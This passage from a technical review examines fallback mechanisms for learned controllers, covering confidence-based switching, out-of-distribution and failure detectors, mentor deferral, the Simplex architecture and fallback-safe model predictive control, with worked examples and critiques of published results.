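- **Some classifier in a known, limited family is always right.** Large neural networks are too flexible for these formulas to give useful numbers. If even the best classifier errs on a share η of inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that errors and rejections together cannot in general be limited to less than a multiple of √η. For η = 1%, that is a multiple of 10%.
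- **Unlabelled new inputs are available.** A robot on the landing cannot wait for thousands more scans. Kalai and Kanade show that a stored batch will do if it comes from the same distribution as the new input, which excludes the first visit to a new building.

Other work relaxes individual assumptions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, some of them corrupted by an adversary, and counts abstaining on an uncorrupted input as an error. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets outcomes change for the same input, as on the wet floor, but only within a known distance of the training outcomes. Planning for the worst case is then equivalent to adding a bonus of half that distance for abstaining. If outcomes change by more than the engineers assumed, the protection is too weak.

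### Testing for the context

Baumann and Schön do not rely on the first observation when it leaves the context unclear. Their pendulum has a pole that can carry no weight or one of two weights, and each of these contexts needs different control settings. A camera photographs the weight before each trial. The algorithm then proceeds in three steps:

1. It estimates the probability of each context from the photograph and calculates a limit on the error of that estimate.
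2. If the probability minus this limit exceeds a threshold, p_safe, it accepts the context.
3. Otherwise it moves the pendulum using settings known to be safe in every context, and compares the motion with stored recordings. It accepts a context whose recording matches closely enough, or else registers a new one.

The trial is then safe with probability at least

(1 − δ_safe) × p_safe × (1 − δ_class) × (1 − δ_MMD).

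The bound is the product of four factors: the reliability of the safe-learning method in a known context, the threshold, the reliability of the error limit and the reliability of the motion test. If each is 0.95, the bound is about 0.81. For a bound of 0.95, each would have to be nearly 0.99. Baumann and Schön set p_safe to 0.8 in simulation, which gives 0.69 if the other three factors are 0.95. When the algorithm runs the motion test, the bound has two factors and is 0.90 if both are 0.95.

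Actual results were far better than the bound. The real pendulum never fell, and there were no failures in 1,000 simulated trials, compared with 55 for a safe-learning method that ignored the weights. Running the motion test before every trial was equally safe but doubled the total time, and using the classifier saved part of the extra time. In another simulation with five contexts, two of them hard to tell apart, raising p_safe from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced misclassifications but made the algorithm run the test more often.

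| Assumption | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|
| At least one group of settings is safe in every context | The motion test can itself cause an accident |
| Contexts change the motion by a known minimum amount | The test can confuse two contexts |
| Well-spaced samples of the motion behave as if independent | The test errs more often than stated |
| The probability of each context varies smoothly with the observation, within a known limit | The error limit is too narrow, and the algorithm accepts wrong contexts |
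| Reward and safety vary smoothly with the settings, and measurement noise is limited | Settings that seem safe in a known context may not be |
| Once the context is known, the observation says nothing more about safety | Even the right context can lead to unsafe settings |

The wet corridor would violate the last assumption if the camera could see the water but the list of contexts had only "corridor".

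The error limit also seems slightly optimistic. It assumes that the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is at most 1/4, but a fair coin scored as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 1/2. That part of the limit should apparently be twice as wide, which would make the algorithm run the motion test more often.

Even in the laboratory, the pendulum did not fully meet the conditions for the guarantee. Baumann and Schön calculate that reliably telling the bare pole from the pole with the first weight would take about 350,000 samples, or half an hour of motion. They used 2,500 samples (12.5 seconds) and still identified the context correctly every time.

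## What do agents gain and lose by falling back when confidence is low?

APPLI's ablation measured how one confidence test affected a robot's travel times. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared three such tests in video streaming. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar could replay the same network conditions with the learned behaviour, with the default, and with each way of switching between them.

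### A video player with a fallback

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but takes longer to download, and playback freezes if the player runs out of downloaded video. The player has to choose a bitrate for each chunk without knowing how fast the connection will be.

The learned behaviour was Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The default was a simple rule that sets the bitrate according to how much downloaded video is waiting in the player's buffer. The score for a whole video was

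quality = Σ R_n − μ Σ T_n − Σ |R_{n+1} − R_n|,

where R_n is the bitrate of chunk n, T_n is the time playback froze while the chunk downloaded, and μ is the penalty for freezing. Suppose μ is 4. Four chunks at bitrates of 3, 3, 1 and 3 with a one-second freeze score 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, while four chunks at a steady 2 score 8. Overestimating the connection can therefore cost much more than being slightly too cautious.

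Rotman and colleagues used two sets of recorded mobile connections and four simulated sets, in which they drew each speed independently from a fixed distribution. The means and standard deviations below follow from those distributions.

| Data set | Mean speed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3G recordings from Norway | Recorded | Recorded |
| 4G recordings from Belgium | Recorded | Recorded |
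| Gamma, shape 1, scale 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamma, shape 2, scale 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Logistic, centre 4, scale 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 1 | 1 |

They trained Pensieve on each data set and tested it on all six, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

### Three signals for switching

Each version of the system computed its confidence from a different signal:

- *Novel states.* A one-class model flagged unfamiliar connections. Its input was the mean and standard deviation of the last ten connection speeds, tracked over several chunks.
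- *Disagreement over actions.* Each member of an ensemble of five Pensieve agents gave a probability to every bitrate. The signal was how far these probabilities lay from their average, after the system had discarded the two most extreme agents.
- *Disagreement over values.* Five networks estimated how much future reward a single Pensieve agent would earn from the current state. The system again discarded the two most extreme outputs and measured the spread of the rest.

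The novelty detector switched to the buffer rule after three consecutive alarms. For the other signals, Rotman and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the same quality as the novelty detector when training and test data matched, so a signal could not look safer under shift merely because its threshold was more cautious.

The novelty detector also trained much faster, in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each Pensieve agent and about four hours for each value network. All three signals took at most about 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible when a decision is due every few seconds.

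However, waiting for several observations delays the fallback. The detector used 5 successive pairs of means and standard deviations for the recorded connections and 30 for the simulated ones. If it waits until it has all of these pairs, it cannot switch before chunk 16 of the 240-chunk test video on a recorded connection, or chunk 41 on a simulated one. Pensieve would then control the first sixth of the video on a simulated connection, no matter how unfamiliar the connection was.

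### Results on matched and mismatched networks

On all six matched pairs, Pensieve without a fallback did best, the three versions with a fallback came next, and the buffer rule came last. Falling back therefore reduced Pensieve's advantage over the buffer rule in familiar conditions.

On the mismatched pairs, the buffer rule usually beat Pensieve, and even choosing bitrates at random sometimes did. To compare results across data sets, Rotman and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random choice scored 0 and the buffer rule scored 1. With each of the three signals, the minimum, mean and median scores were higher than plain Pensieve's. The table compares the three signals.

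| Signal | Minimum | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel states | Best | Best | Close to value disagreement | Below value disagreement |
| Value disagreement | Second | Second | Close to novel states | Best |
| Action disagreement | Worst | Worst, below random choice | Slightly the best | Similar to novel states |

Action disagreement had a slightly better median than the other signals but a mean below random choice, so a few pairs with very low scores must have pulled the mean down. For example, if 29 pairs scored 1 and one scored −40, the median would be 1 and the mean −0.37. The rescaling divides by the gap between the buffer rule and random choice, so it can exaggerate these failures when that gap is small. But an operator who cares about the worst case still has good reason to avoid this signal.

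Rotman and colleagues attribute the difference between the other two signals to how readily they switch. The novelty detector falls back whenever the connection looks unfamiliar, which limits the damage. Value disagreement can leave Pensieve in control of an unfamiliar connection if the value networks agree, and this sometimes works better than falling back.

The data sets may have favoured the novelty detector. The simulated connections differ only in how their speeds are distributed, and the detector's inputs were the mean and standard deviation of recent speeds. A change in the order of fast and slow periods would be harder to detect from those inputs.

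The buffer rule scores 1 on every mismatched pair by definition, so an operator could get that score by never using Pensieve. Using Pensieve with a fallback is worthwhile only if its gain on familiar connections outweighs its remaining loss on unfamiliar ones. If the gain were 0.2 and the loss 0.1, it would do better on average than the buffer rule alone as long as fewer than two-thirds of connections were unfamiliar.

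*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a more recent benchmark, reports a similar contrast in the control of computing resources. A learned controller trained on one pattern of demand met its service targets without violations on three other patterns, but had many violations on two with sudden bursts. A tuned rule based on current processor use had no comparable problem. The paper attributes this to the rule not having been trained on any distribution, which is slightly overstated because somebody tuned the rule under some conditions. The results also show that a shift need not make learned behaviour fail. On the three patterns without violations, a fallback could not have reduced them.

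### Why good agents disagree

Rotman and colleagues conjecture that action disagreement did badly because equally good agents can choose differently. One agent might download a few chunks at a low bitrate to build up a reserve, while another uses a medium bitrate throughout. Both may score well, yet they disagree even on the connections they trained on. Matching the novelty detector's quality on those connections requires a threshold loose enough to allow this disagreement, and that threshold may also allow the disagreement that a new connection causes.

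The value networks have less of this problem because they all estimate one agent's future reward, which has a single right answer. So do context classifiers, since those trained on the same labels should all call an ordinary corridor a corridor. Learned driving policies, however, might pass a pillar on different sides.

The switching rule may have contributed too. The system compared the threshold with the variance of the disagreement over the last five chunks, rather than the disagreement itself. If the agents disagreed strongly but by the same amount on every chunk, the variance would be zero and the system would keep using Pensieve. This cannot be the whole explanation, because value disagreement used the same rule and did much better. Rotman and colleagues did not test their conjecture directly, for example by measuring how much the agents disagreed on matched data.

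### Detecting a change and preventing an accident

The streaming study measured quality but did not measure harm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can you trust your Agent?* whether detecting unfamiliar situations makes a learned system safer. They first had to define "unfamiliar" for an agent that acts over time, since such an agent has no list of known classes to compare with.

The strictest definition of distribution shift counts everything the agent did not meet in training. It gives the strongest assurance about the agent's behaviour but does not allow for generalisation. Looser definitions depend on a measure of similarity, which can compare single states, whole sequences of states, or how the next state follows from the current state and action. It can also compare physical properties such as friction, the meaning of what the agent observes, the expected reward, or the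 task. A detector built on one of these definitions can miss changes that matter under another.

Their experiment used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The learned policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes and had no accidents. An accident meant dropping the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes to the box.

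Three detectors monitored the arm. The first compared each state with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The second predicted a sequence of future states, and the third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action. For these two, large prediction errors counted as signs of an unfamiliar situation. Each detector's threshold accepted 99% of familiar time steps.

Haider and colleagues replayed every episode that had an accident to find out whether a fallback could have prevented it. They worked backwards from the accident until they found a moment when stopping the arm's motors would have avoided it. A detector succeeded only if it raised an alarm by that moment. The counts of timely alarms below are calculated from their published rates.

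| Change | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | Timely alarms, nearest neighbours | Timely alarms, sequence model | Timely alarms, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 43 | 49 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
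| Total | 198 | 151 | 90 | 108 | 122 |

AUROC, the usual detection score, was a poor guide to how much a detector improved safety. The three detectors had almost identical average scores (90%, 89% and 90%), but PEDM gave a timely alarm for 122 accidents and the nearest-neighbour detector for only 90. With the heavy box, these two detectors' scores differed by just two percentage points (78% and 76%), but PEDM gave more than four times as many timely alarms.

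One reason is that the box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it, so a detector that compares single states has little evidence of a problem before then. The detector can still raise its AUROC by recognising unfamiliar time steps that come after the accident.

Another reason is that unfamiliar situations are often harmless. Of the 500 altered episodes, 302 had no accident, and the published rates imply that PEDM raised an alarm in 227 of these. Stopping the arm at every alarm would have interrupted those 227 episodes and prevented at most 122 accidents, which is almost two harmless episodes interrupted for each accident prevented. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would have interrupted all 302, because all of them had been altered.

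The fallback also limits the benefit. Stopping could not prevent 41 of the 68 accidents with the moving box, presumably because the box kept sliding towards the edge of the table. No detector can help in those cases without a better default. Haider and colleagues never let a detector trigger the fallback during an episode, so 122 is an estimate, which assumes that stopping before the last safe moment is also safe.

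Researchers still disagree about what counts as unfamiliar for such agents. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish states that the agent rarely met in training from environments that respond differently to its actions. The box near the table's edge is a rare state, while the heavy box responds differently. The nearest-neighbour detector did best near the edge and PEDM did best with the heavy box, which fits this distinction. Prashant and colleagues propose one detector for both kinds of change and report up to 17% better detection than earlier methods, but they did not measure how many accidents it prevented.

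### Asking a mentor for help

A fallback can also hand control to a more capable helper, such as a human operator. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

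The mentor was another agent, which had trained with the coin in varying places. At each time step, the ordinary agent could act or let the mentor choose the action. Five versions deferred to the mentor when the agent's action probabilities or logits suggested uncertainty. Two others applied Deep SVDD, a one-class model, to either the game's images or the agent's internal features.

All seven versions did better than the agent alone. But asking for help at random worked better than any of the five signals based on actions, and about as well as the two based on observations. The signals therefore added nothing to the benefit of having a mentor.

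The timing of the requests explains much of this. With the action-based signals, the agent asked for help mostly when it had already missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, where it found no coin. Random requests came throughout the game, so the mentor could often steer the agent before it missed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds for asking at percentiles of the agent's confidence in training. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on about 20% of steps in the altered game as well. Its confidence was therefore about as high overall as in training, even though its goal was now wrong.

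Trinh and colleagues then trained two policies on the altered game to learn when asking was useful. Such training would not be possible in a real deployment, but it shows how much better the timing of requests could be. Both policies did far better than asking at random, and they also did better than the mentor playing alone. The policy that received the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without it, mostly near ledges.

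Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin. In training, running right was enough to get the reward, so the agent did not need to recognise the coin. The hospital robot's classifier would have the same problem if its features left out the number of small objects.

### When to hand over control

One video game is a narrow basis for judging these signals. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation. The agent learned on one set of tasks and then faced different ones, where an expert was available at a cost. The reward at each step was

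r = R − α × R̄ when the expert acts, and r = R when the agent acts,

where R is the reward from the task, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is the price of help, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the expert earns a reward of 10 in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1, and α is 0.5. Each step of help then subtracts 0.05 from the agent's reward. If the agent earns 6 alone and 9 with help on 40 steps, the penalty for help is 2, and the net reward rises from 6 to 7. Leaving every step to the expert would earn 10 with a penalty of 5, for a net reward of 5. Danesh and colleagues scored each method across a range of penalties because the right balance differs between users.

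No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a suitable frequency, was again among the strongest methods and beat more elaborate ones in several environments. Signals based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the CoinRun result. Danesh and colleagues suggest that logits are often good enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than how its surroundings look.

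Random requests may do well here partly because the expert trained on the new tasks and usually acts better than the agent, so the amount of help can matter more than its timing. Timing should matter more when the default is a cautious rule that does worse than the learned behaviour in most places. A random fallback with the same frequency would still be a useful comparison for any confidence test. Neither the APPLI experiments nor the streaming study included one, so part of the reported benefit could have come from using the default more often.

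Danesh and colleagues also tried setting the threshold without access to the expert or the new tasks. They trained a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks, then ran it on the full range of training tasks with the ordinary agent as its expert. For the real test, they used the threshold that worked best in this simulation. Methods that used the simulation performed best in 14 environments. Replacing the simulation with a perfect forecast of test performance changed little in most environments, so choosing among thresholds was not the main difficulty.

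That result probably overstates how well the rehearsal works, because Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not make it resemble the real test closely enough. The rehearsal also requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. The hospital robot's engineers could try something similar by training a classifier on a few corridors and testing its threshold in the others, but they would have to guess how much harder a stairwell is than an unseen corridor.

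Performance improved more when a more flexible policy for asking replaced a threshold on a single signal. When Danesh and colleagues trained such a policy on the test tasks, it did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. The raw observations usually helped, while the agent's internal features and action probabilities were less informative by themselves.

### Predicting failure in robots that follow instructions

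A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models succeed on 80–90% of the tasks they trained on, but only 30–60% of new ones. Stopping at every new task would therefore lose many successes. The paper's detector, also called SAFE, predicts failure instead of unfamiliarity.

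SAFE is a small network that computes a failure score from the model's internal features. It learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts at several tasks. A conformal method then sets a threshold for each moment of an attempt. With a 10% target, at most 10% of new successful attempts should trigger an alarm at any point, if they are exchangeable with the successful attempts used for calibration.

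Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks excluded from its training. The table gives AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, averaged over simulated benchmarks.

| Signal | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability among the model's output tokens | 55.8% | 61.6% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance to successes and failures | 80.3% | 67.5% |
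| Nearest neighbours among successes and failures | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| SAFE | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The token row covers only the two models that output tokens. SAFE kept most of its accuracy on new tasks, while the Mahalanobis distance lost nearly 13 points. But on a real robot, no method scored above 64% on new tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures in those more varied tasks had less in common.

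The promised limit on false alarms held approximately in two of the five benchmarks, but false alarms exceeded it in the other three. This is expected because the calibration attempts came from known tasks and the test attempts came from new ones.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more reliable under such shifts. They added distracting objects to scenes and reworded instructions, ran the robot again, and used the new recordings both to train the detector and to set its threshold. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The failure rates are calculated from the scores for always predicting failure.

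| | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 36% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| F1, always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| F1, SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| F1, SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, most of all with π0 on the real robot. But in that setting, always predicting failure gave a higher F1 score than SAFECAST did at any threshold that Rajaprakash and colleagues tried. The detector could still be useful, because F1 doesn't count the successful attempts that a detector correctly leaves alone, and a robot that always stopped would never finish a task. Its lower score does mean that it either missed many failures or raised many false alarms, and an operator would need to know which.

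The training examples still have to resemble the shifts the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that combining new scenes with reworded instructions in training gave the best F1 in simulation. Their other measure compares the share of failures detected with the share of successes wrongly flagged across thresholds. By that measure, the combination helped OpenVLA but was the worst choice for π0, so more variety in training did not reliably improve results.

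### What happens after the alarm

Neither SAFE nor SAFECAST acted on its alarms. Gu and colleagues compared the alarms with failure times that people had marked on the videos afterwards, and found that SAFE could often detect a failure early, potentially before it happened. This comparison doesn't show whether intervening then would have saved the attempt. Gu and colleagues note that a robot that freezes may recover by itself or stay stuck, so even a person cannot always tell when to step in. Rajaprakash and colleagues leave the use of alarms to call for human help to future work.

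Early tests of intervention have been discouraging. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports that Soddy and colleagues could predict one vision-language-action model's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably raised its success rate. The paper also cites work in which alarms came too late or led to unnecessary interventions, and its own analysis identifies recovery as the bottleneck.

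An audit of 193 failed attempts by a household robot model suggests why recovery is hard. An estimated 24% of failures involved the wrong target, and another 19% occurred because the robot lost track of which steps it had completed. Stopping might prevent damage in these cases, but the robot would still have to find the right object or work out what to do next. Retrying the same movement makes more sense when the robot chose correctly but fumbled, particularly if it has succeeded at the task before.

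## When is the default behaviour safe to fall back on?

Falling back to the default behaviour prevents harm only if four conditions hold:

- The default works in the unfamiliar situation.
- The default can recover from the state in which it takes over.
- The switch comes early enough.
- Repeated switching does no harm.

### When stopping is dangerous

The usual default for a self-driving car is to stop. The industry standard SAE J3016 calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that the least risky state available may still be unsafe because its risk is unacceptably high.

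Stopping can be a dangerous default for an automated car. The standard example is stopping in a motorway lane, where other traffic is much faster and moving the car again has its own dangers. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that a remote operator's connection could fail halfway to the hard shoulder, or a faulty car could swerve into the next lane. The operator may have no acceptable option. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself where stopping would be dangerous, even if it can handle normal driving there. A poor default can therefore be a reason not to use a learned behaviour that works.

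*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects real incidents in which self-driving cars caused problems by stopping. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked traffic. In 2026, a self-driving car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered the car away. The incidents come from news reports and public records, so they do not show how often stopping causes harm or how many crashes it prevents. The San Francisco case shows that a default that is harmless for one vehicle can be harmful when many vehicles use it at the same time.

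The hospital robot has a similar problem on the stairwell landing. Its laser misses the stairs, so under the slow default settings it would treat the open space ahead as free floor. The default is better there than the corridor settings, but the robot could still fall down the stairs. Stopping would be safer, unless the robot blocked people's way.

One response is to choose the fallback when it is needed. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to help generate a fallback plan on the spot and accepts a plan that avoids known failure states. On the landing, this would help only if those failure states included falling downstairs and the system recognised the stairs.

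### A stopping example

Suppose a robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². At speed v, its stopping distance is

d = 0.5v + v² / 2.

The table applies these assumed figures to the speed limits in four of APPLI's groups of settings.

| Settings | Speed limit (m/s) | Distance before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (narrow gap) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
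| Default | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| B2 (corridor entrance) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| B1 (open area) | 1.91 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 2.78 |

With the B1 settings, the robot needs about 2.8 m to stop, compared with about 0.4 m for the default. If it first recognises the landing 2 m before the stairs, it will reach them at about 1.25 m/s while braking.

The robot is still moving at its old speed when its settings change. If it switches from B1 to the default instead of stopping, it travels about 2.7 m before slowing to the default's limit of 0.50 m/s. APPLI's majority vote would add at least 0.8 m to this distance, because with five scans a second and a window of five, the third vote for the default comes at least 0.4 seconds after the first.

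This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that APPLI reduces to the default planner in the worst case. A robot that falls back to the default settings may have to stop from 1.91 m/s, which never happens if it always uses those settings. Falling back can therefore be worse than using the default alone.

### The Simplex architecture

Whether the default can recover depends on the robot's current state, so a designer can make the switch depend on that state as well as, or instead of, confidence. This is the idea behind the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha that describes it as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, set out, it has three parts:

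- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that nobody has verified
- a simpler safe controller
- a monitor that decides which of them is in control

The monitor relies on a set of *recoverable states*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy every safety constraint. An admissible state is recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A robot travelling at 1.91 m/s one metre from the stairs is in an admissible state, since it has not fallen, but not a recoverable one.

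*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose safe controller brakes. At speed v and with maximum deceleration a, the rover's state is recoverable if its braking distance, v²/(2a), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A monitor checks each action the neural network proposes, and the safe controller takes over if the action could make the state unrecoverable within one time step.

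Suppose the rover is moving at 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and is 0.65 m from a wall. The network proposes speeding up to 1.1 m/s over the next tenth of a second. That would leave about 0.55 m, but the rover would need 0.61 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the action. Staying at 1 m/s would be acceptable because the rover would need only 0.50 m to stop.

The rule does not depend on how familiar the situation is or how confident the network is, so it would stop a confident network from driving into a wall and allow an unfamiliar but harmless manoeuvre. It is a strong protection when engineers can calculate the recoverable states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground in this way, with a predefined roll and pull as its safe manoeuvre.

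The calculation is harder for a robot among people. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, including the position of every obstacle. If stairs are missing from the robot's map and sensor data, the switching rule will classify a robot heading towards them as recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that the rule's quality depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues used limits on speed and distance from obstacles for their rover, because writing equations that cover every unsafe situation can be difficult.

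### Testing the recovery and the trigger

Engineers can test recovery by starting the default from the states in which it would take over. *SafeExplorer* (2026) recommends collecting states in which the robot would otherwise fail, running the recovery policy from each, and recording how often it prevents the failure. Testing the hospital robot's default from a standstill would not show whether it can recover when it takes over at speed.

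A recovery policy can do well on this check even if the system switches to it too late or not at all. In *SafeExplorer*'s tests on a simulated two-legged walker, the recovery policy recovered from 96–99% of the states in this check. But in some versions of the system, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the trigger never fired, so even a perfect recovery policy could have prevented at most 39% of them. The trigger failed because of how it measured distance from danger, so engineers need to test the trigger and the recovery policy together as well as separately.

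A fallback may have little time to act. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that hands a walking robot over to a balancing policy if it predicts that the robot cannot recover, or if the prediction is very uncertain. This reduced falls at every strength of push. Under the strongest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a high-confidence prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. A fallback with the half-second delay from the stopping example would have about 0.08 seconds left to act on average, and less in some falls.

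### When switching itself does harm

Two controllers can each be stable and become unstable when they alternate, a risk that Nesti and colleagues also mention. Suppose a robot has a sideways error p and a heading error h, in arbitrary units. Controller A changes (p, h) to (2h, 0), and controller B changes it to (0, 2p). From (1, 1), either controller removes both errors in two steps. But if they take turns, starting with A, the errors become

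(1, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16),

and keep growing. Verifying each controller separately would not reveal this.

Switching can also trap a robot without making it unstable. Suppose APPLI's confidence is 0.85 at the entrance to a narrow gap and 0.75 inside it. The robot enters with the A1 settings and switches to the default inside, where the planner fails and the robot backs out. Confidence then rises, and the robot goes in again. The majority vote doesn't prevent this if each phase lasts longer than the voting window.

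One remedy is *hysteresis*, which sets a lower confidence threshold for abandoning a behaviour than for adopting it. If the robot adopts A1 at a confidence of 0.8 but abandons it only below 0.7, it gets through the gap. However, the lower threshold also delays some correct fallbacks.

The traditional Simplex design avoids repeated switching by leaving the safe controller in charge permanently once it takes over, so the robot may never finish its task. Phan and colleagues propose two ways to return control to the neural network. The system can simulate the network for several steps and switch back only if the safe controller would not have to intervene, or it can wait until the state is well inside the recoverable region. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead blends the outputs of the two controllers to avoid sudden transitions. Blending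 needs its own safety check, because if one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average can send the robot straight into the pillar.

A fallback can also hide faults in the learned behaviour. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers to balance a pendulum by replacing each unsafe action with a safe one and using the replacement as the training example. When they tested these controllers from 1,000 starting states, every run included an unrecoverable action. Controllers that were instead penalised for their own unsafe proposals produced no unrecoverable actions. A learned behaviour trained with the fallback switched on may therefore be unsafe without it.

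### Planning so that a fallback always exists

The Simplex monitor intervenes just before recovery becomes impossible. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies robots that depend on a learned vision model, which may suddenly become unreliable. Its method makes the robot plan ahead so that it can always recover.

Their method uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. It also needs a *recovery set*, meaning states in which the robot can stay safe without the vision model. For a delivery drone, this could be any landed position in a field. At each time step, the robot does the following:

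1. It estimates its state from the camera and allows for errors up to a fixed limit.
2. It makes one plan for its task and another that reaches the recovery set without using the camera. Both plans must begin with the same action.
3. It carries out that action and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, it follows the stored plan.

The fallback therefore affects how the robot behaves before anything goes wrong. The hospital robot would always have to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of floor known to be safe. With 2 m of such floor and the assumptions in the stopping example, its speed limit would be 1.56 m/s. It would have to slow down before the landing, and also before many harmless doorways.

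Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested the planning with a simulated drone and a perfect monitor. When vision failed during a landing, their drone followed its fallback plan and flew away, while one that planned only for working vision crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a plan that reached the far side. A comparison drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed came down on the road.

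A further experiment used a real detection signal in a flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In the experiment, rain, snow or darkness could reduce visibility. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers set the alarm threshold with 100 recorded runs and then tested it on 900 more. With a 10% limit on the risk of failure, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback triggered, the aircraft would have failed without it.

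Fewer than one in five fallbacks were therefore unnecessary, a much smaller share than in the robot-arm study by Haider and colleagues. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason is that Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone set their threshold to catch vision errors too large for the controller to tolerate, so an unfamiliar image that caused only a small error did not count as a fault.

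They prove that the probability of staying safe for a whole run is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of calibration runs in which vision failed, and D measures how much failures in use differ from those in calibration, from 0 to 1. With δ at 5%, 49 failures in calibration and no difference, the bound is 93%. If D is 0.2, the bound drops to 73%. If the aircraft meets a kind of weather unlike any in the calibration runs, D could be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

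The proof also assumes that the measurements still available after vision fails are accurate, and the result depends on what counts as safe. In the simulation, the only danger was leaving the runway, so a stopped aircraft was always safe. At a busy airport, stopping could be dangerous, as it is for a car in a motorway lane. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

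### Is unfamiliarity the wrong trigger?

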